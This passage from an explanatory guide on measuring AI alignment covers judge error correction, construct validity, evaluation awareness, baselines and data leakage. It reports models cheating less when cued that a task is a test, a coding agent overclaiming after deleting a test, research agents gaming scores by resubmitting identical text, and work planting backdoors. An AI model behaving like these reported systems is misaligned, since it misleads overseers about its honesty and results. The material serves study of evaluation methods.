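That protection disappears when the error rates differ between the arms. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful in both arms, so the treatment has no effect on harm. The judge's specificity is 95% in both. But the treatment changes how the model writes, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies in the control arm and only 70% in the treated arm.

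- Control: 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%
- Treated: 0.70 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 18%

The treatment seems to have removed almost a fifth of the harmful replies. The 4-point difference will recur in every rerun, even with new seeds, new test items and newly written code, as long as the same judge scores the replies. A bigger experiment makes this false effect look more convincing. With 400 replies per arm, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so a careful reader would attribute the result to chance. With 4,000, it is 0.9 points, and the difference is highly significant.

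The style of a reply can substantially change a judge's error rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news or as stories. A human annotator who did not see the original labels agreed with them for at least 99% of the rewritten replies, so the harm had survived. The team then ran four safety judges on each version. Bullet points made little difference. With stories, a widely used judge from the HarmBench safety benchmark missed 36% of the harmful replies, up from 12%, and its false alarms fell from 22% to 14%. If 20% of replies were harmful, the measured rate of harmful replies would fall from 35% to 24%, so a training method that only taught a model to tell stories would appear to make it substantially safer.

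The miss rate of LLaMA Guard, another of the four judges, hardly changed, and all these percentages are rough because they are based on only 50 harmful replies. Style also has limits as an explanation for the drop from 42% to 25% in the deception experiment. If the true lie rate stayed at 44% and the judge's specificity at 95%, its sensitivity would have to fall from 89% to about 50% to produce the whole drop, a much larger shift than Eiras and colleagues saw.

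Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the style. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then followed up with prompts that applied more or less pressure. An automatic scorer that combined rules with a language model counted unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 responses, which most researchers would accept as validation. But its false-positive rate ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another. The samples were too small to establish that the rates really differed.

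Crayton then compared the automatic scorer with the reference rater on 300 matched cases. In the automatic scorer's ratings, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. In the reference rater's, the rise was 2.3 points, which chance could explain. A second rater from another company also gave 2.3 points. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and one barely changed in size. The reference rater was also a language model, so the study measures disagreement between automatic raters, not error against the truth.

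### The wording of the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one reply from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge all the replies under 12 prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm but varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim analysis or a single overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

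The measured harmful rate for DeepSeek V3, one of the six models, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. The rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from incidental wording, not from the type of analysis or the persona. DeepSeek's rates differed by 20.1 points between two versions of the same instructions, one addressed to an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other to a "seasoned content safety specialist".

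Using the same judge prompt for every model doesn't solve this. DeepSeek's rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one prompt and 32 points above it under another. The middle of the ranking was also unstable. When Zhang resampled the test items, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places between prompts in 84% of the samples. The top and bottom ranks were more stable. DeepSeek had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it, though the gap between MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 was small enough to reverse in about half the samples.

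Much of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the measured rate moved by 39.6 points. Those requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The rate moved by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. The wording of the judge prompt therefore seems to matter most where people would also disagree about what counts as harmful. The study has no human labels, so it shows that different prompts produce different results but can't establish which results are correct.

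### Judges checked against people

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* to test whether judges that agree well with people on standard test sets still do so when the replies come from different models, concern different kinds of harm, or answer prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. People rated each reply from 1 to 5, and those rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful.

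One automatic judge had already flagged every reply in the set as harmful. Human raters agreed in 1,437 cases (22%) and rated the other 5,205 (78%) harmless; the paper's text swaps these two percentages. The raters counted even instructions that would fail in practice as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so a narrow definition of harm is unlikely to explain so many false alarms.

The team then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it depended on which model had written the replies. For plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on replies from a larger Gemma model. If an experiment used this judge to compare two models, such a difference in accuracy would affect its result.

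These figures do not measure the judges' general accuracy, because the sample contains only replies that one judge had already flagged and leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge classifies correctly. Replies that one judge misclassifies also tend to be misclassified by others. The choice of sample can change the results considerably. Under the neutral prompt, 67% of the positive verdicts from Crayton's scorer were correct on a deliberately difficult sample, compared with 96% on a balanced one. But a reported harmful rate is made up of flagged replies, so each wrong flag raises it. These errors accumulate when an evaluation samples many replies to each request and counts a success if the judge flags any of them.

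### Judges that favour their own text

A judge may also be biased towards text that it or a similar model wrote. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

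Studies that control for quality in other ways still find some self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model had written each answer changed it by only about 8%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference on coding tasks even among texts that were equally predictable to the judge, and the bias was stronger when the judge recognized its own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly to them.

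In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections instead of generated text, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. These results are compatible with the seemingly contrary finding above if there are two biases, one from labels and one from the text itself, and hiding names removes only the first.

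Self-preference confounds an alignment experiment when one arm's writing becomes more like the judge's. Suppose a research agent writes the 1,000 training examples for the deception experiment, and a copy of the same model is the judge. Fine-tuning then makes the tested model write more like the judge, which may rate its replies more favorably as a result. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk, unless the two judges have similar preferences.

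### Correcting the measured rate

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with two equally harmful arms, the control arm gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17/0.85, or 20%. The treated arm gives 0.13/0.65, also 20%, so the false effect disappears.

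This correction works because it uses separate error rates for each arm. If the agent had instead measured one sensitivity for both arms together, it would have got the average, 80%. The corrected rates would then be 22.7% and 17.3%, and the false effect would grow from 4 points to 5.3, because the correction divides by a number smaller than 1 and so magnifies any bias it hasn't removed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave a near tie, still about 5 points too favourable to Qwen. The interval was more than 100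 points wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied.

The correction therefore assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled data as on the data being corrected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction stays valid if the labelled data contain a different share of correct answers, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Differences in length, style or topic can break that condition. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges correctly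 identified 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest records of an agent's actions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Applying the sensitivity measured on short records to an agent that takes many steps would badly underestimate its success rate.

Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 human-labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that the correction requires this assumption. The formula also can't correct the results of a judge that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that when a judge reports a rate of 0%, readers cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

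Small labelled samples also make corrected estimates imprecise. In another comparison, Crayton used 48 labelled responses per prompt to correct an 11.3-point difference. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

### Human labels from each arm

The safest way to meet the assumption is to draw replies at random from each arm and have people label them without knowing which arm they came from. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method (PPI for short) that uses such labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity at all:

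true rate ≈ judge's rate on all replies − (judge's rate − human rate, on the labelled replies)

Suppose people label 200 replies from the treated arm and find 40 harmful. The judge flags 36 of the 200, because it misses 12 harmful replies and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones. Its rate is 2 points too low on this sample, so the estimate for the whole arm is 18% + 2%, or 20%. In 200 replies from the control arm, the judge flags 44 and people again find 40 harmful, so the estimate is 22% − 2%, also 20%.

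PPI assumes that the labelled replies are a random sample of the arm, but it assumes nothing about how the judge errs. If the labelled replies come from elsewhere and have a different true rate, PPI can be biased where the older correction would still be valid. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise when both methods apply. The table applies the published variance formulas to the example, with 4,000 judged replies per arm and another 200 per arm that both the judge and people label. The true difference is zero.

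| Method | Average estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 4.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Correction with shared error rates | 5.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Correction with separate error rates | 0 | 3.8 points |
| PPI | 0 | 3.0 points |
| The 200 human labels per arm, without the judge | 0 | 4.0 points |

Only the two methods with the smallest standard errors give the wrong answer. The table also shows that the judge adds little to 200 human labels in this case. If the judge is poor enough, plain PPI can do worse than the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are uninformative.

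The method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies a minimum standard for judges used with the older correction. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 20%, both must be at least about 89% before the corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes was good enough for its task, although a judge reached the standard on an easier benchmark.

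Human labels on a random sample also protect rankings. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a correction shared across the agents never produced the right order in 250 attempts and was off by up to 24.5 points. Random human audits, combined with a method closely related to PPI, kept the bias below 0.3 points. They recommend these audits as the default whenever the budget allows.

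### Several judges or several prompts

Using more judges is cheaper than paying people, but it can make each arm's measured rate more precise without removing a false difference between the arms. Suppose three judges with the same error rates vote on each reply in the example, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote raises sensitivity from 90% to 97% in the control arm and from 70% to 78% in the treated arm, and specificity to 99% in both. The measured rates become 20.0% and 16.3%, so the false effect shrinks only from 4 points to 3.8.

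Real judges do worse than this because they make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that for several kinds of request, their judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings.

Several judge prompts are more useful as a robustness check. An agent could commit to five prompts before seeing any results, score the saved replies with each, and report all five effects. If the drop in lying ranges from 2 to 17 points, its size depends on the judge's instructions. If it stays near 17, the wording is unlikely to explain it, but the judge could still be misreading the fine-tuned model's new style under all five prompts. Checking for that requires human labels. The deception experiment has 800 replies across its two arms, so at a minute each, one person could label them all in about 13 hours.

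## Whether the metric measures the alignment property

If people labeled all 800 replies in the deception experiment and agreed with the judge on every one, they would confirm that the lie rate fell from 42% to 25%. The model still might not have become more honest, because the lie rate on one kind of test item is only a proxy for honesty.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, and it applies to honesty in a language model for the same reason.

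### Three scores for honesty

An agent studying honesty could count how many factual questions a model answers correctly, using a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. It could measure how often the model lies under pressure, as in the deception experiment. Or it could count how often the model claims a success it hasn't achieved in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) took the last approach with 8,600 coding sessions and found severe overselling in around 2% of them. In one session, the coding agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert.

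These scores can disagree. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Lies under pressure | Sessions with false claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 3% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 6% |
| C | 80% | 35% | 1% |

Model A has the most factual knowledge, but that doesn't stop it from lying. Model B rarely lies under pressure, perhaps because it evades the question. Model C describes its own work accurately but makes false statements when a prompt rewards them. An agent could call any of the three the most honest by choosing which column of the table to cite, and a rerun would reproduce every number in the table.

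Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmark makers define the property, measure only that property, and justify the claim that the score represents it. Benchmark articles often omit much simpler precautions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 articles Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

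### Patterns that come from the metric

The choice of metric can also create a pattern that looks like a discovery. In 2022 researchers reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. Small models scored near zero on tasks such as adding long numbers, while models above a certain size did well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rule often produced these jumps.

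Many of these tasks gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If a model independently gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model improves steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, progress became smooth. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain sudden abilities by scoring them harshly. Anyone who repeated the original experiments with the same metrics would have seen the same sudden jumps.

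Later work has narrowed this conclusion. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's training error falls below a threshold, even with smooth metrics. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. It can also be the right way to score a task where a partly correct answer is useless, such as adding up figures for an accountant.

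In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported a related problem for safety research, which is that many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, closely follow models' general capability. They measured capability by combining dozens of models' scores on ordinary ability tests. Even within one topic, the result could depend on the metric. For calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common score rose with capability and another mostly did not, because the first also rewards getting more answers right.

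A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really give fewer false answers. But a better score may then reflect only a more capable model, not separate progress on safety. Ren later led the team behind the MASK benchmark, which separates lying from being wrong. In its 2025 results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

### Tests that the model recognizes

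A well-chosen metric can still mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose the agent extends the deception study to office work. The model summarizes poor sales figures for a manager who is clearly hoping for good news, and the figures are in a file called "honesty_test_03.csv". A model that notices the name may work out what the task is for and report the figures accurately. It will do so in every rerun, because the file name is part of the saved experiment. A real company would call the file something like "q3_sales.csv", which wouldn't give the model that clue.

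Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. It could explain the entire result of the original deception experiment. Suppose the model lies on 50% of the items it takes for real and 10% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20% of the items, the measured lie rate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

In an invented case, if fine-tuning raises recognition to 62.5% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 25%. Fine-tuning could plausibly have this effect because the training examples and the test items share a format, and the model could learn to recognize that format. The improvement would then disappear in real use.

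More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a test procedure cannot distinguish between two models that behave identically under it, however differently they behave elsewhere. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the prompt did so only implicitly. Because the model was built for this demonstration, we can't infer from it how common the behaviour is.

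### How often models notice, and whether it matters

Current models are good at spotting tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies beat its predecessors.

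This measure has its own validity problems. Every model found real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 less test-like than those by other models, so part of the score reflects who wrote the transcript. The question also reveals what to look for, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly.

Checking only whether a model mentions the test probably misses many cases in which it recognizes one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to separate MASK prompts from real conversations. At the best layer, this worked better than chance for every model, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK prompts showed no sign of suspecting a test. The internal signal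 and the replies were almost unrelated from prompt to prompt, so it isn't clear that the signal amounts to awareness in any strong sense. In the two models whose training they could follow, the separation improved after fine-tuning on example conversations.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Across a set of honeypots without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it still exploited the flaws in an ordinary coding task and seemed to lie and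 overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5, so its low honeypot score was a poor guide to its honesty. The findings come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and stating the correct purpose had the opposite effect to stating an incorrect one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

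For the sales task, this suggests trying at least three file names, such as "q3_sales.csv", "honesty_test_03.csv" and "arithmetic_test_03.csv", and keeping everything else fixed. If the model misreports the figures equally often with all three, the name isn't causing the misreporting, though the model may still recognize the test from something else.

### Attempts to hide the test

Researchers have tried to remove such clues. *ANCHOR* (2026), a system for auditing agents that use a computer's command line, generates the files the agent will find. One model extracts only ordinary details from the harmful scenario, such as the person's job, industry and daily tools. Another uses those details to write mundane emails, expense reports and meeting notes. Adding this and other realism tools raised the overall harm score from 82.1 to 85.9, so the less realistic tests may have slightly understated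 the risk.

The UK AI Security Institute went further by simulating the working environment of a real coding assistant. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary tasks in this simulation and asked models to pick which of two transcripts was simulated. The best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models found the simulation more test-like than real use. A realistic environment doesn't remove suspicion caused by the task itself. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same tasks came up in real use, they would arouse the same suspicion, so the test would still be representative.

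A third approach is to suppress the model's internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that suppressing one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects. This suggests that the model looked somewhat better in ordinary tests than it was. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Heidari and colleagues found that altering such a signal too strongly can degrade the model's output.

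Evaluation awareness remains common in the latest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of it influencing a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

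### Three research runs at Arcadia Impact

Research agents add another problem because they work to raise whatever score they are given. In 2026, the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact published a detailed study of three automated alignment projects. In each, a team of about four to six Claude agents submitted findings, received scores from a held-out evaluation, and could read one another's work on a shared leaderboard. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

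The researchers also used check-ins. They copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without the competition. An agent could lie in a check-in, but many answers were candid.

The first project was to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red with dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing parts. The score was accuracy on held-out data, provided that the model stayed coherent. It rose steadily, and the human researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, another had begun optimizing directly against the held-out score, and a third had decided that this score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping for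 a lucky one. The researcher had missed this, though Arcadia judged that it had not spoiled the run overall.

In the second project, agents tried to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive further fine-tuning. Their first methods already got the top score, so the agents built harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the three projects, and attributes the success to the agents pursuing the purpose of the task once they could no longer chase the score. That may be right, though the task may also have suited them better.

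The third project was the most open-ended. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions by talking to it, and language models judged the post. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting identical text. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring weights and offered their own draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. Arcadia notes that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this, since the agents may have taken the one-sided brief to mean that misbehaving or misrepresenting results was acceptable.

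Arcadia then repeated the second and third projects from the beginning. This was looser than rerunning saved code, because the agents made all their choices again. In the second project, they again found the score saturated, built stronger tests and tried similar strategies. In the third, Arcadia changed the model from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, changed the number of agents, extended the run from 6 to 16 hours and did not intervene. Like the original agents, the new ones resubmitted identical text. Both teams also settled on the same main evidence, the share of a popular testing tool's code that Claude had written.

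The good project and the bad one both recurred, which shows that a strategy can recur with a different model and still be worthless. If sound and unsound work are about equally likely to recur, recurrence is hardly evidence for either. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about systematic errors applies here, since a habit that models share can look like independent confirmation. Three projects and two repetitions, all with models from one company, are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

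### Evidence that a metric is valid

Several measures with different weaknesses are more convincing than one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for bad behaviour. A model may recognize a fixed test. Monitoring avoids artificial tasks but may not cover rare, dangerous situations. If a training method improves results on all three, it probably did more than teach the model one test format.

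Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. In Anthropic's August study, for example, Petri audits supported the benchmark results, but a model that recognized both as tests could have done well on both. Measures scored by the same judge also share that judge's errors.

Predicting behaviour in a new setting is a harder test, because the prediction can fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those seen after release. For types of banned content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a conventional set of difficult prompts. The simulated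 conversations also raised about as little suspicion of testing as real ones.

The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", a kind of cheating, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The method also covers only situations that users already create, so it provides little evidence about a model that has new capabilities or is given a new kind of job. Because the same automated graders scored both the simulation and the real conversations, a forecast could match the measured rate even if the graders misclassified the behaviour.

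Researchers can test a grader by planting cases it should catch. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any model, and every flagged transcript they reviewed was a false alarm. They had difficulty tuning the grader because they had no real examples to check it against. Running the grader on transcripts from a model deliberately trained to sabotage would show whether it catches sabotage.

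For the deception experiment, an agent could train three copies of the original model: one to lie more under pressure, one to evade more, and one to be honest only when a prompt looks like a MASK item. A valid measure of honesty should get worse for the first copy and should not improve much for the other two. The lie rate would get worse for the first copy, but it would probably improve too much for the other two.

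Even a metric that passes all three checks may miss dishonesty that arises on its own, because planted behaviour can be cruder and easier to find. Detection also depends on what investigators can access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

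## Weak baselines, missing controls and leaked data

Suppose the lie rate is a good measure of honesty, and fine-tuning on 1,000 factual questions with pressuring texts did cut it from 42% to 25%. The agent concludes that practice under pressure makes the model more honest, but it compared the fine-tuned model only with the original one. If fine-tuning on the same questions without the pressuring texts would also have cut the rate to 25%, the pressure contributed nothing. The fine-tuning itself would be unnecessary if adding "Answer honestly" to the original model's prompt lowered the rate to 24%.

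An agent can also include the right baseline (the simpler or earlier method) but make the comparison unfair. Suppose two training methods are equally good. Each gives a true lie rate that varies with settings such as the learning rate, averaging 35% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The agent tries 50 settings of its own method and one of the old method. The best of the 50 will be about 2.25 standard deviations below the average, or 26%, while the old method gets about 35%. This 9-point gap resembles the gap that luck creates when an agent picks the best of many runs, but new test items won't remove it, because the chosen setting really is better than the average one. The agent has to tune the old method as thoroughly as its own. Giving one method a larger model or more computing time creates the same problem.

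### Three audits of machine learning

Machine learning researchers have found this problem in their own literature several times. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a design from 1997, with two designs from 2016 that had beaten it in published comparisons of language models. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated search. The paper used the same automatic tuner for all three and gave them equal numbers of parameters. The table shows each model's perplexity on a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

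| Design | Earlier published score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

These models had between 24 and 28 million parameters. The newer designs did at least as well as their papers had reported, but the ranking changed because the LSTM improved most. Melis and colleagues think that earlier researchers had tuned the RHN more thoroughly than the LSTMs they compared it with, though they could not rule out that their own setup favoured LSTMs. Retraining with new seeds changed scores by roughly 0.4, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS is probably real. The LSTM also scored best on a second dataset and roughly tied with the RHN on a third. Comparing the models this fairly took a lot of computation, since tuning a single model could take about 1,500 trials.

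Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed deep learning methods. They could reproduce the results of only seven using the original code and data. They then added simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users liked, and tried 35 settings for each. These baselines often beat six of the seven methods. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to every user put the right item in the top five for 54% of users, while the deep learning method did so for 42%.

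The seventh method beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The comparison mostly used the deep learning methods' published settings but tuned the baselines afresh, which may have slightly favoured the baselines. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible deep learning methods.

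The third audit covered metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned 14 methods the same way, with 50 rounds of search each, and trained the best version of each ten times. On bird photos, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy, at 68.1%. On car photos, it reached 81.8% and the best newer method 85.5%. On product photos, the figures were 73.1% and 76.2%. The best newer methods therefore did improve accuracy on cars and products, but only by three to four percentage points.

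Part of the original gap arose because later papers copied low scores for the old methods instead of running those methods again. Some of these scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper that had implemented the methods badly. One widely cited paper also used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any training on the bird photos, that network scored 48.7%, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network.

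An audit that tests every method under identical conditions can underrate a method that needs different ones, just as the original papers underrated older methods. Musgrave and colleagues trained every method on batches of 32 images. One recent method did poorly on the bird dataset at that size but caught up with the others with batches of 256.

### Data leakage

A comparison can also go wrong because information about the test gets into training. Suppose the agent writes several questions about each fact, shuffles them and then divides them into training and test items. Half of the 400 test items concern facts that the model saw in training. Fine-tuning cuts the number of lies on those 200 items from 84 to 16, while the number on the other 200 stays at 84. The total falls from 168 to 100, or from 42% to 25%, although the model lies as often as before about facts it didn't see in training.

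Rerunning the experiment gives exactly the same result, and changing the seed gives roughly the same overlap and a similar result. Someone who reads the script can see that it splits the questions instead of the facts, and can then score the two halves separately in minutes.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They describe eight types in three groups:

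- The training and test data are not properly separate. For example, researchers fill in missing values using both sets together, or choose the model's inputs by looking at both.
- The model uses information it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test data don't match the claim. A study may claim to predict gene mutations in new patients but test on other samples from the patients it trained on.

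Their survey found 22 reviews that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the project's running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it includes only reviews that found errors. It may also miss many cases, since most reviewers in the original survey read the papers without checking the code.

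Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. They found 12 papers with complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and these were the only four with leaks. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors from the papers alone. The project considers a successful rerun too weak a standard for reproducibility, because code with outright bugs would pass.

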